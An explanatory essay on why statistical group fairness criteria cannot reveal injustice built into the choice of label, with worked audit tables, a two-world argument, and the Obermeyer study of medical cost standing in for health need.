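# Why group fairness criteria miss harms created by the choice of label

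## Labels, audits and the three fairness criteria

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions for judging whether a predictive system treats different groups of people alike. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, need extra care, do well in a job or be arrested again. To check whether a system disadvantages women or Black applicants, an auditor compares its results across groups. Demographic parity requires the system to select people at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are conditions on the system's errors, and to count errors an auditor needs a right answer for each person. That answer comes from the label, a recorded value such as whether the borrower defaulted, what the patient's care cost or how a supervisor rated the employee. If the label is itself unjust to a group, the auditor counts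 errors against the wrong answers.

### What an audit compares

The data for an audit fit in a table with one row per person, containing the system's prediction, the person's group and the label. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for such audits, and its *API Docs* call the label column y_true and describe it as "the set of true values".

For example, a company may want software to predict which applicants will do well in a job. It has the application files of past employees and the ratings, from 1 to 5, that supervisors gave them after a year. The developers count a 4 or a 5 as "good", train a model to predict from the application file whether an employee is "good", and keep back some employees' records for testing. The auditor runs the model on those records and checks each prediction against the rating.

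The company cares about job performance, which can't be measured directly. Social scientists call this a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that research on fairness in computing needs the term because developers tend to confuse constructs with the numbers that represent them. One of their simpler examples is socioeconomic status. A researcher who uses income to represent status assumes a specific relationship between the two (in the crudest model, they are equal) and assumes that the income records are accurate. Either assumption can fail. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which totalled a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

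The supervisor's rating is a proxy label, a recorded quantity the company uses in place of the construct. It rests on the same two assumptions, that supervisors' opinions track performance and that the form captures those opinions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a 2026 paper on human labelling, takes this view of annotation in general and models each label as a mixture of the property of interest and the cognitive, contextual and social influences on the annotator.

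An employer can choose among several proxies for employee quality. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments. Fifteen offered assessments they could customize for the client, and vendors generally let the client choose what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or length of stay. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) shows how using another proxy, past salary, can cause harm. If a company equates employee quality with past salary, existing pay gaps by gender and race appear as gaps in quality.

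When the auditor checks predictions against the ratings, the ratings also serve as the reference label, the label an evaluation treats as correct. Engineers often call it ground truth. The proxy used to train a model and the reference label used to score it are often the same column of data, as they are here, but a company could train a model on ratings and test it against sales.

The outcome space is the set of values that a label can take. In the example, supervisors chose from five values, but the auditor has two because the developers merged the lower three into "not good". *The Voice of Equity* (2026), an audit of systems that detect cognitive impairment from speech, uses three values: healthy control, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) defines a far larger outcome space, which holds transcripts, scores, class labels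 and generated speech, and places the ground truth inside it.

### The criteria in words and formulas

The prediction is Ŷ, the label is Y and the group is G. Ŷ = 1 means the model picks the person as a likely good performer, and Y = 1 means the supervisor's rating was good. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) is the share of group 1 that the model picks.

Demographic parity holds when the model picks the same share of each group:

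P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

Y does not occur in this formula. It does occur in the two criteria that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced to machine learning. Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to people with a good label, and holds when the model picks the same share of them in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)

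This share is the true positive rate. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and, in addition, equal treatment of people without a good label, for whom a pick counts as a mistake:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 2)

The share in this last formula is the false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds more generally, requiring the prediction to be independent of group given the label. Once a person's label is known, their group gives no further information about the prediction. This definition also covers labels with more than two values.

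Many systems produce a score R, such as a 0.7 probability of a good rating, before anyone draws a line between yes and no. Calibration across groups holds when people with the same score have good labels equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = 2), for every score r

A stricter version also requires the share to equal r, so that in both groups 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have good ratings. If a model outputs only yes or no, the auditor checks the share of good labels among the people the model picked and among those it did not pick. Calibration thus compares labels among people with the same prediction, while equal opportunity compares predictions among people with the same label.

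### A worked audit

Suppose the auditor has records for 400 employees, half of them in each group. The counts are invented.

| | Rated good | Not rated good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, picked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Group 1, passed over | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Group 2, picked | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Group 2, passed over | 10 | 120 | 130 |

Every criterion follows from these counts by division.

| Quantity | Criterion | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
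|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share picked | Demographic parity | 100/200 = 50% | 70/200 = 35% | 15 points |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | 80/100 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% | 0 |
| False positive rate | Equalized odds | 20/100 = 20% | 30/150 = 20% | 0 |
| Good ratings among the picked | Calibration | 80/100 = 80% | 40/70 = 57% | 23 points |
| Good ratings among the passed over | Calibration | 20/100 = 20% | 10/130 = 8% | 12 points |

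The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly but fails demographic parity and calibration. An auditor who had chosen equalized odds beforehand would report no disparity, while one who had chosen demographic parity would report a large one.

The gap in picks comes entirely from the supervisors' ratings, because the error rates are the same for both groups. Supervisors rated 100 of the 200 people in group 1 as good, a base rate of 50%, and 50 of the 200 in group 2, or 25%. The share picked equals the true positive rate times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times the share not rated good. For group 1 that is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and for group 2 it is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35.

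If the table lost its "rated good" and "not rated good" columns and kept only the totals, the auditor could still compute the share picked, but nothing else. Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that an auditor can check without labels. The course text *Group Fairness Metrics* shows this in its sample code, which passes the labels to the selection-rate function because the software expects them, but marks them with the comment "is ignored".

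Once the labels are set, the criteria depend only on how often each combination of prediction, group and label occurs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that eight numbers determine this joint distribution when each variable has two values. Two audits with the same eight numbers therefore get the same result on every criterion.

The company could remove the gap in picks by lowering the cutoff for group 2. Suppose it now picks 100 people there, 45 of the 50 with good ratings and 55 of the 150 without. Demographic parity then holds, but group 2's true positive rate rises to 90% and its false positive rate to 37%, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both fail. The share of good ratings among those picked in group 2 also drops from 57% to 45%. Hardt and colleagues make a related criticism of demographic parity. A model that matched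 every label perfectly would pick 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds.

Conflicts between calibration and equal error rates are also general. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a calibrated score can have equal averages across groups, both for people with positive labels and for people with negative labels, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Their theorem is about conflicts between criteria that use the same label, not about whether that label is appropriate.

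### Where the criteria came from

The formulas are older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to the decade after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when psychologists and education researchers asked whether tests for jobs and college places discriminated by race. Richard Darlington's 1971 criterion of zero correlation between group and test score is close to demographic parity. Nancy Cole's 1973 definition is equivalent to equal opportunity, and Petersen and Novick defined equalized odds in 1976.

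These researchers also had a label, which they called the criterion score. In Anne Cleary's early study of the SAT, the American college entrance test, the criterion score was students' later college grades. Robert Thorndike recognized the difficulty in 1971, when he wrote that discussion up to then had presumed that the available criterion score was "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure".

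Hardt and colleagues openly make a similar presumption. Their method needs data that records each person's group and "true outcome", such as default on a loan. Their own case study shows how much the default rate can depend on how default is defined. It uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, and counts a person as in default if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the next year and a half to two years. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, the default rate by that definition is 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because a higher rate makes the difference between their two criteria easier to see. That is reasonable for an illustration, but a lender deciding on one new loan would presumably care more about the 2% rate.

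The label also affects how a model is corrected. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust a trained model without retraining it, by setting a separate threshold for each group, with some randomization where equalized odds requires it. They calculate the thresholds from the joint distribution of score, group and label. In the credit study, a lender keeps 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity, and these profits depend on the same definition of default. Hardt and colleagues also prove limits for criteria of this kind, and in their conclusions they advise users to choose reliable target variables and warn that the measurement of a target may itself be biased.

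### How auditors compute them now

Current toolkits reduce each criterion to a single number. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* measures demographic parity as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and equalized odds as the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. IBM's software averages the two gaps instead, according to IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric*. For the company that lowered its bar for group 2, the gaps are 10 and 17 points, so Fairlearn's method returns 0.17 and IBM's returns 0.13. Both figures are correct, but a firm that promised to stay under 0.15 would fail with Fairlearn's method and pass with IBM's.

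Fairlearn can also compute the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest. In the original table that is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" from US federal employment law. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the rule has no validity outside that setting, and even within it, a breach does not by itself establish illegal discrimination.

The same guide notes that equalized odds assumes the target variable is a good measurement of what the model is supposed to capture, and that this assumption may not hold. The software cannot check it and accepts any column the user supplies as y_true. The assumption is also easy to forget. In the invented hiring data of *Group Fairness Metrics*, the label records whether an employer hired the applicant, but a few pages later the explanation of equalized odds refers to "suitable" candidates. The two are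 equivalent only if past employers hired every suitable applicant and nobody else.

Recent work on auditing has mostly addressed a different weakness, chance variation in small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the standard practice as computing one metric on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold. Fairlearn's demonstration, which has 18 records in three groups, shows the risk. Its equalized odds difference is 1.0, the largest possible, because one group contains a single person with a negative label and another contains two. Ferrara and others replace the fixed threshold with confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, which help auditors separate a real gap from noise. These methods don't address an error that every supervisor shares. If an auditor collects ten times as many ratings, the interval around the gap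 narrows, but the gap is still measured against those supervisors' opinions.

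## The argument that these criteria cannot test the label

If all supervisors underrate the same group, an audit that uses their ratings as the reference label will not reveal it. The general argument has three premises:

1. Each criterion depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and label.
2. The same joint distribution can occur in two worlds where the label relates differently to the construct it stands for.
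3. One of those worlds can contain an injustice that the other lacks.

Each criterion therefore gives the same result in both worlds, so an auditor can't use that result to tell which world they are in.

### Two worlds with the same audit

Suppose a health programme covers 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Its records list 500 people in A and 250 in B as needy, and a system selects exactly those people for extra care. The records for group A are correct. In world one, 500 people in group B are needy and the records miss half of them. In world two, only 250 people in group B are needy and the records list them all.

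| | Group A | Group B, world one | Group B, world two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| True positive rate against the records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate against the records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Listed as needy among those passed over | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate against actual need | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Actually needy among those passed over | 0% | 33% | 0% |

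An auditor with only the records can compute the first four rows, which are the same in both worlds. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration hold perfectly, and demographic parity fails by 25 points. The last two rows require knowledge of actual need. In world one, 250 people in group B go without care that equally needy people in group A receive. The last row shows that calibration also fails in world one when it is measured against actual need instead of the records. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (2025) studies how to train a score that is calibrated across groups for the true labels when only biased labels are available.

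A better system can also fail the audit. Suppose developers in world one build a system that selects all 1,000 people who are actually needy and nobody else. It selects 250 of the 750 unlisted people in group B, so the false positive rate measured against the records is 33% in group B and 0% in group A. The system therefore fails equalized odds, and an auditor might conclude that it favours group B. In world two, a system that selected the same 250 extra people would produce the same figures, and the auditor would be right to conclude that it favours group B.

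Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found errors of this sort in experiments with simulated and real data. Performance gaps measured against biased labels could make the wrong group look disadvantaged and mislead a developer choosing between models. Collecting more data with the same kind of label could make the bias worse.

Their definition of label bias compares how often the label matches the construct in each group. With Y for the label and Y* for the construct, label bias exists when

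P(Y* = Y | G = 1) ≠ P(Y* = Y | G = 2)

In world one the records match actual need for 100% of group A and 75% of group B, while in world two they match for everyone. Li and colleagues observe that the data alone can't establish label bias in this sense, because it depends on what the system is supposed to predict. For example, medical spending can be a biased label for health need but a perfectly accurate label for spending. Someone therefore has to specify the construct the label is meant to measure before anyone can determine whether the label is biased, and that construct is often missing from the data.

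The definition does not distinguish between the two types of error. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the records wrongly list 100 healthy people in group A as needy and miss 100 needy people in group B. The records would match actual need for 90% of each group, so there would be no label bias under this definition, even though the errors help group A and hurt group B. In later work the same researchers compare the two types of error separately, which solves this problem.

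### Oblivious measures

Hardt and colleagues proved a related result in their 2016 paper. They call a property of a predictor "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the group and the prediction (or score). Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are oblivious, and so is demographic parity, which uses only part of that distribution. Hardt and colleagues worked with such measures because outsiders often have a company's scores but not its formula or training data, and because judging individual features requires causal assumptions or subjective interpretation.

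To show what oblivious measures miss, they describe two scenarios. A lender is a convenient example for both.

In Scenario I, the lender knows which language an applicant speaks at home and has a record of their financial activity. Language reveals the applicant's group and is otherwise unrelated to repayment. Financial activity is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two, so applicants with identical financial activity get different scores because of their group. Hardt and colleagues compare this to profiling. A score based on financial activity alone would satisfy equalized odds.

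In Scenario II, the lender knows the applicant's wealth. Wealth differs between the groups, and it alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is wealth. This score doesn't seem directly discriminatory, but it fails equalized odds. To satisfy that criterion, the lender has to adjust the score according to group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

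They then choose numbers that make the two scenarios statistically identical. The two groups, G = 1 and G = −1, are equal in size, and Y is 1 for repayment and −1 for default. The chance of repayment in group g is 1/(1 + e^(−2g)), or about 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. In Scenario I, language equals G, financial activity equals Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the best score R* is the sum of language and financial activity. Within group g, scores are centred on g + 1 for people who repay and g − 1 for people who default.

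In Scenario II, Hardt and colleagues give wealth exactly this mixture of two bell curves in each group, and set the chance of repayment at wealth x to 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Bayes' rule gives the same chance for a score of x in Scenario I. The log odds of repayment in group g are 2g, and a score of x adds 2(x − g), for a total of 2x, which does not depend on group. The joint distribution of label, group and best score is therefore the same in both scenarios. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is R* − G in both, so the joint distributions still match when that score is included.

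Suppose two applicants have scores of 1 and −1, which correspond to repayment chances of 88% and 12%. In Scenario I, they could have identical financial activity and differ only in group, while in Scenario II, one is wealthier than the other. No oblivious test can distinguish these scenarios. Data on all the features would not distinguish them either, because wealth in this construction equals the sum of the other two features. An auditor would have to know what the data columns mean or make assumptions about which ones cause which.

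This result is about features and causal structure. Both scenarios take Y as the true outcome, and neither involves a construct that Y might misrepresent. Applying it to labels takes a further step, which turns out to be easier to prove than the original result. Let X stand for all the features an auditor has, and add the unmeasured construct Y*. The full distribution is then a product:

P(X, G, Y, Ŷ, Y*) = P(X, G, Y, Ŷ) × P(Y* | X, G, Y, Ŷ)

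The data determine the first factor but don't restrict the second. They are therefore equally consistent with a perfect label, where Y* always equals Y, and with a label biased against some people in group B, whose Y* is 1 but whose label is 0.

In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, a paper on speech recognition, Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) argue that equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity "cannot surface harms that are constituted by the choice of ground truth itself". They say this is because all three condition on a fixed ground truth, although they later acknowledge that demographic parity conditions only on group. The two-world argument reaches the same conclusion without that premise, since it requires only that the criteria are oblivious.

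### Whether other data can separate the worlds

The most serious challenge to the argument comes from methods that are said to find or correct biased labels without any true labels for comparison. These methods use the features, which the fairness criteria ignore.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025) propose one such method, DeCoLe, in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*. For each group, it trains a separate model to predict the recorded label from the features, then averages the predicted probabilities of a positive label separately for people with positive and negative labels. It flags a negative label as suspect if the person's probability is at least as high as the average for positive labels, and a positive label if the probability is no higher than the average for negative labels.

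Suppose that in the health programme 500 people in group B have medical files showing chronic illness, including all 250 people listed as needy. The model gives these 500 people a probability of 0.5 and everyone else in the group 0. The average probability is 0.5 among the people listed as needy and about 0.17 among the rest. DeCoLe therefore flags the 250 people who have a chronic illness but are not on the list.

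The same data and flags could arise in two worlds. In world one, the flagged people are exactly the needy people whom the records missed, so every flag is correct. In world two, every flag is wrong because the flagged people are ill but do not need the extra care, perhaps because they have family at home, which the files don't show.

DeCoLe's guarantee doesn't cover world two. Li and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the mislabelled people if fewer than half of the labels are wrong for each true value in each group, and if the model's probabilities match the label's error rates, with some allowance for noise. Without noise, the second condition requires everyone in the same group with the same true value to get the same probability. World two violates it, because some people who don't need care get a probability of 0 and others get 0.5. An auditor can't check this condition without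 knowing who needs care. The guarantee doesn't cover world one either, because the records miss exactly half of the people in group B who need care. The method happens to work there, but it would fail if the people missed by the records rarely saw a doctor, since their files would then be as empty as those of healthy people.

Li and colleagues tested the method on hate speech data, where it consistently beat other ways of finding label errors. They could measure its success because that dataset also has higher-quality labels to check against, which they describe as rare.

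*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for software that outlines objects in pictures. Its audit, which needs no true outlines, works when bias is moderate and weakens when the bias affects a whole subgroup. In a collection of skin images, the audit found an elevated error rate although no bias had been artificially added, but there were no clean labels to confirm this. The paper advises readers to treat such results as indicators of possible label bias, not estimates of the true error.

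Other methods make their assumptions about the groups or the source of the bias. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* assumes that unbiased labels once existed and that an agent who meant to be accurate, but was biased against certain groups, overwrote them. Under that assumption, developers can correct for the bias by giving some data points more weight in training. According to Li and colleagues, the method chooses the weights using only each person's group and recorded label, to satisfy a fairness constraint. If the constraint were equal selection rates, the method would push the health programme towards selecting more people from group B in both worlds, which would be a mistake in world two.

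*How to be fair?* (2024) works out how much such assumptions can establish. If true labels are equally common in every group and a specified kind of label bias alters them, some datasets are very unlikely to result. The paper derives a condition for identifying these datasets, which gives each group a range of values. In one example the ranges are 1/3 to 5/6 and 1/6 to 2/3, which overlap, so label bias could have produced the data. The test can therefore provide evidence against label bias as the explanation for a dataset, but a dataset that passes might still have accurate labels and groups that really differ.

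An auditor could also assume a causal model, as *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* proposes for proxy labels such as expected health spending. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) objects that earlier causal methods are very sensitive to the structure of the model, which in most cases nobody can verify. All these methods can tell the two worlds apart if their assumptions are true. The second premise should therefore be that one dataset fits several worlds unless the auditor has independent reasons to exclude some of them.

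### Whether the difference is an injustice

The third premise is a moral claim, and someone could reject it by arguing that fairness is about how a decision maker uses the information available. The programme treated everyone on its list alike, and its staff may have had no way of knowing about the other 250 people in group B. On this view, world one is unfortunate but not unjust.

That point about blame is reasonable, but it matters less for an audit meant to find out whether a group is at a disadvantage. Half the people in group B who need care miss out on it, whoever is at fault. Even a reader who prefers to call this a harm must accept that the criteria cannot reveal it.

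The premise also requires that there be a fact about who is needy. For some labels there may be no such fact. Choi and colleagues argue that a transcript of speech can legitimately include or omit hesitations, depending on its purpose. The same recording then has several defensible reference labels rather than a single hidden truth, and an audit normally uses one of them.

### What a second label changes

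Suppose the programme pays doctors to examine all 2,000 people, and the auditor recalculates equal opportunity with the doctors' findings as the reference label. If the findings are accurate, the true positive rate in world two is 100% for both groups. In world one it is 100% for group A and 50% for group B, so the same formula now reveals the problem.

The auditor couldn't distinguish the two worlds by analyzing the original records, but could do so by having doctors examine a few people. In world one, a third of the 750 people passed over in group B are needy. If doctors examined 20 of them at random, the chance of finding no needy person would be about 3 in 10,000. In world two, they would never find one.

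Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen levels in Black patients about three times as often as in white patients, according to research cited by Li and colleagues. The researchers could see this because they also had measurements from blood samples. An audit that used the oximeter readings as its reference label could not have found the error.

This refutes the broad claim that equal opportunity can never help expose a faulty label. The narrower claim, that it cannot do so when the faulty label is also the reference label, still holds. The new information comes from the doctors' examinations and from the auditor's decision to trust them over the records. Choi and colleagues accept this use of the criteria and say that auditors can meaningfully reapply them within each transcription convention.

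The second label may also have errors, and the two-world argument applies to it too. It can still be useful, because if two labels for the same construct disagree much more often in one group, at least one of them has a problem there. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, especially when both depend on the same process. For example, medical costs and doctors' notes both miss people who never see a doctor.

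*Fairness On The Ground* found that fairness papers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. For labels that people assign, it adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separately measures how well someone can distinguish cases and how readily they say yes. This method also requires a source of ground truth.

### When a gap appears but its cause does not

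"Cannot detect" is accurate for equalized odds in the health programme, where the gap is zero in both worlds, but too strong for demographic parity, which shows a 25-point gap. An auditor who saw that gap might well investigate and find the missing people.

The gap alone gives no reason to suspect the records, because it is just as large in world two, where they are accurate. It becomes evidence when combined with other information. If a reliable health survey found that need was equally common in both groups, the gap would be a strong sign that the records miss people in group B, even if the survey did not identify those people.

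Hardt and colleagues also write that satisfying their criterion does not prove fairness and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They recommend using it to find concerns that need further scrutiny. The argument therefore supports only the claim that an oblivious criterion, without outside information, cannot show whether the label is the source of an injustice. Sometimes the criterion will show a disparity without identifying its cause, and sometimes it will show no disparity.

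### The Pokémon Theorem

Another recent result sounds similar but has a different basis. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that satisfying a finite checklist of fairness criteria never certifies that a model is fair.

In their framework, a criterion compares the average of some function of people's data between two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the model selects a person and 0 if it doesn't. A finite number of such comparisons can miss a difference between the groups. For instance, two groups can have the same average income and the same spread of incomes but differ in how many people are very poor.

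In the proof, Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector δ, in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction v. A criterion holds when v is perpendicular to δ, meaning ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. If the groups still differ when every criterion on the list holds, δ is not zero, and its direction gives another criterion that fails. The same reasoning applies to error rates when the groups are compared among people with the same outcome.

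It is easy to read too much into the theorem. Any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness under it, so the criterion that fails may compare something nobody considers relevant. Smola and Smola advise designers to choose criteria deliberately for the people a model affects. They also note that a finite list of criteria is enough if the auditor cares only about a limited class of comparisons, such as all weighted sums of ten features.

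Adding well-chosen criteria to a checklist shrinks the largest difference that can remain. In data from COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, that difference became too small to measure after two criteria. An infinite list can remove the difference if the list is "dense", meaning that it leaves no direction unchecked. But Smola and Smola show that requiring such lists leads back to conflicts like the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved between calibration and equal error rates. They call these older results "incompatibilities", because certain criteria cannot hold together, and their own result an "insufficiency", because satisfying the criteria guarantees nothing.

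Their theorem takes the outcome Y as given, so it does not address a faulty label. In the health programme, every function of the recorded data has the same average in world one as in world two, so even an infinite checklist would give identical results. The label can also be faulty where the theorem reveals no problem. If the recorded data were identical for groups A and B, every comparison between them would come out equal, but the records could still be missing half the needy people in group B.

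## A poor stand-in for what matters: medical cost and health need

The invented health programme has a real counterpart. Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and other help. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used product predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

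### How the hospital selected patients

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and could see the software's inputs, its scores, the label its developers had chosen and the patients' later medical records. Outside auditors rarely get this much access. The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all with health insurance.

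The software takes a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, and predicts the patient's total medical spending the following year. Its developers left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

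Cost was the usual label in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools. The choice is understandable because insurers already record costs for every patient, sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

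### Equal costs but unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, first on their medical costs in the following year and then on how ill they were.

| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | Average cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Top 5% of scores | Average cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

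The first two rows are a calibration test that uses average dollars instead of the share of positive labels. The differences are 3% and 4%, and the researchers found that costs were roughly equal between the groups at every level of the score. By this measure, the software was close to unbiased.

In the third row, the score fails the same test with a different reference label. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood marker of long-term sugar levels, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated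 that differences of this size correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent an average of $1,801 less per year on those who were Black. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. It spent less on inpatient surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

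Comparing only average costs would hide this gap. Care for Black patients in the sample cost more on average than care for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20.

The study did not establish why spending differed, but it suggests two kinds of explanation from earlier research. Poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, because patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or their children. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

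A more accurate prediction of cost doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compares a new cost model, Franklin, with HCC, the formula Medicare uses to adjust payments to insurers. Among Black beneficiaries, HCC explained 14% of the variation in costs (on a logarithmic scale) and Franklin explained 48%. HCC placed 10.1% of them in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, while Franklin placed 15.8% there, close to the 16.0% whose actual costs were in the lowest tenth. This is an improvement for setting payments, because Medicare needs to predict costs. But if a hospital used Franklin's predictions instead of HCC's to decide who needs extra care, more Black patients would be at the bottom of its list.

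### Whether equalized odds would have revealed the problem

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration but did not report true or false positive rates against cost, so their study doesn't show that the software satisfied equalized odds. It may well have failed, since Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that a calibrated score usually has unequal errors when base rates differ between groups.

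However, the audit would have tested predictions of cost. To calculate the error rates, an auditor would first turn cost into a yes-or-no label, for instance by counting everyone who costs more than $35,000 as positive. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient are equally ill but their costs differ by the average amount, with $36,000 spent on the White patient and $34,199 on the Black patient. Only the White patient is then labeled positive, so if the software selects only that patient, the audit counts both decisions as correct. Software that predicted every cost perfectly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, and it would still select only the White patient from every such pair.

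*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organizations, warns that basic accuracy checks will not reveal this bias.

### Who would have been selected

To estimate how much the bias affected access to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They compared the White patient just above a cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

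A hospital should not expect to reach the 46.5% figure by installing better software, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. The simulation also only replaces White patients with Black patients, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never gets a place. The figure is best understood as measuring how far the original selection was from equal health at the margin.

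### Choosing what to predict

The developers' decision to use cost is an example of problem formulation, which Passi and Barocas (2019) describe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* as the work of turning a vague goal into a variable that a model can predict. They spent six months observing a corporate data science team, including its work on a special financing project for car loans. The team's definition of the problem was always open to negotiation, and people rarely considered ethics explicitly when settling it.

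Passi and Barocas describe three ways in which the choice of target can disadvantage a group. The quality an employer chooses to predict may be less common in one group. The recorded data may measure the target less accurately for one group, as when arrests are used to measure crime. Or the target may be harder to predict for one group from the available data. Medical cost is an example of the second case, the only one that requires the label to be wrong.

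A formulation can also be objectionable when the measurement is accurate. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Instead of giving a $20,000 scholarship to one poor student, a university can split it among four richer students who will pay the rest of their fees, and earn an extra $240,000 over four years. The model may predict enrolment well, but a critic would object to the university's goal.

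Obermeyer and colleagues experimented with other labels, and their results give reasons to doubt a similar defence of the hospital software, which holds that cost is the right label if the programme's goal is to save money, and that the complaint is really about priorities. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the researchers looked at the patients with the highest 3% of scores.

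| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, but the differences were modest. The share of Black patients in the top group varied much more, from 14.1% to 26.7%. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would have little reason to suspect that the choice of label could nearly double the number of Black patients selected.

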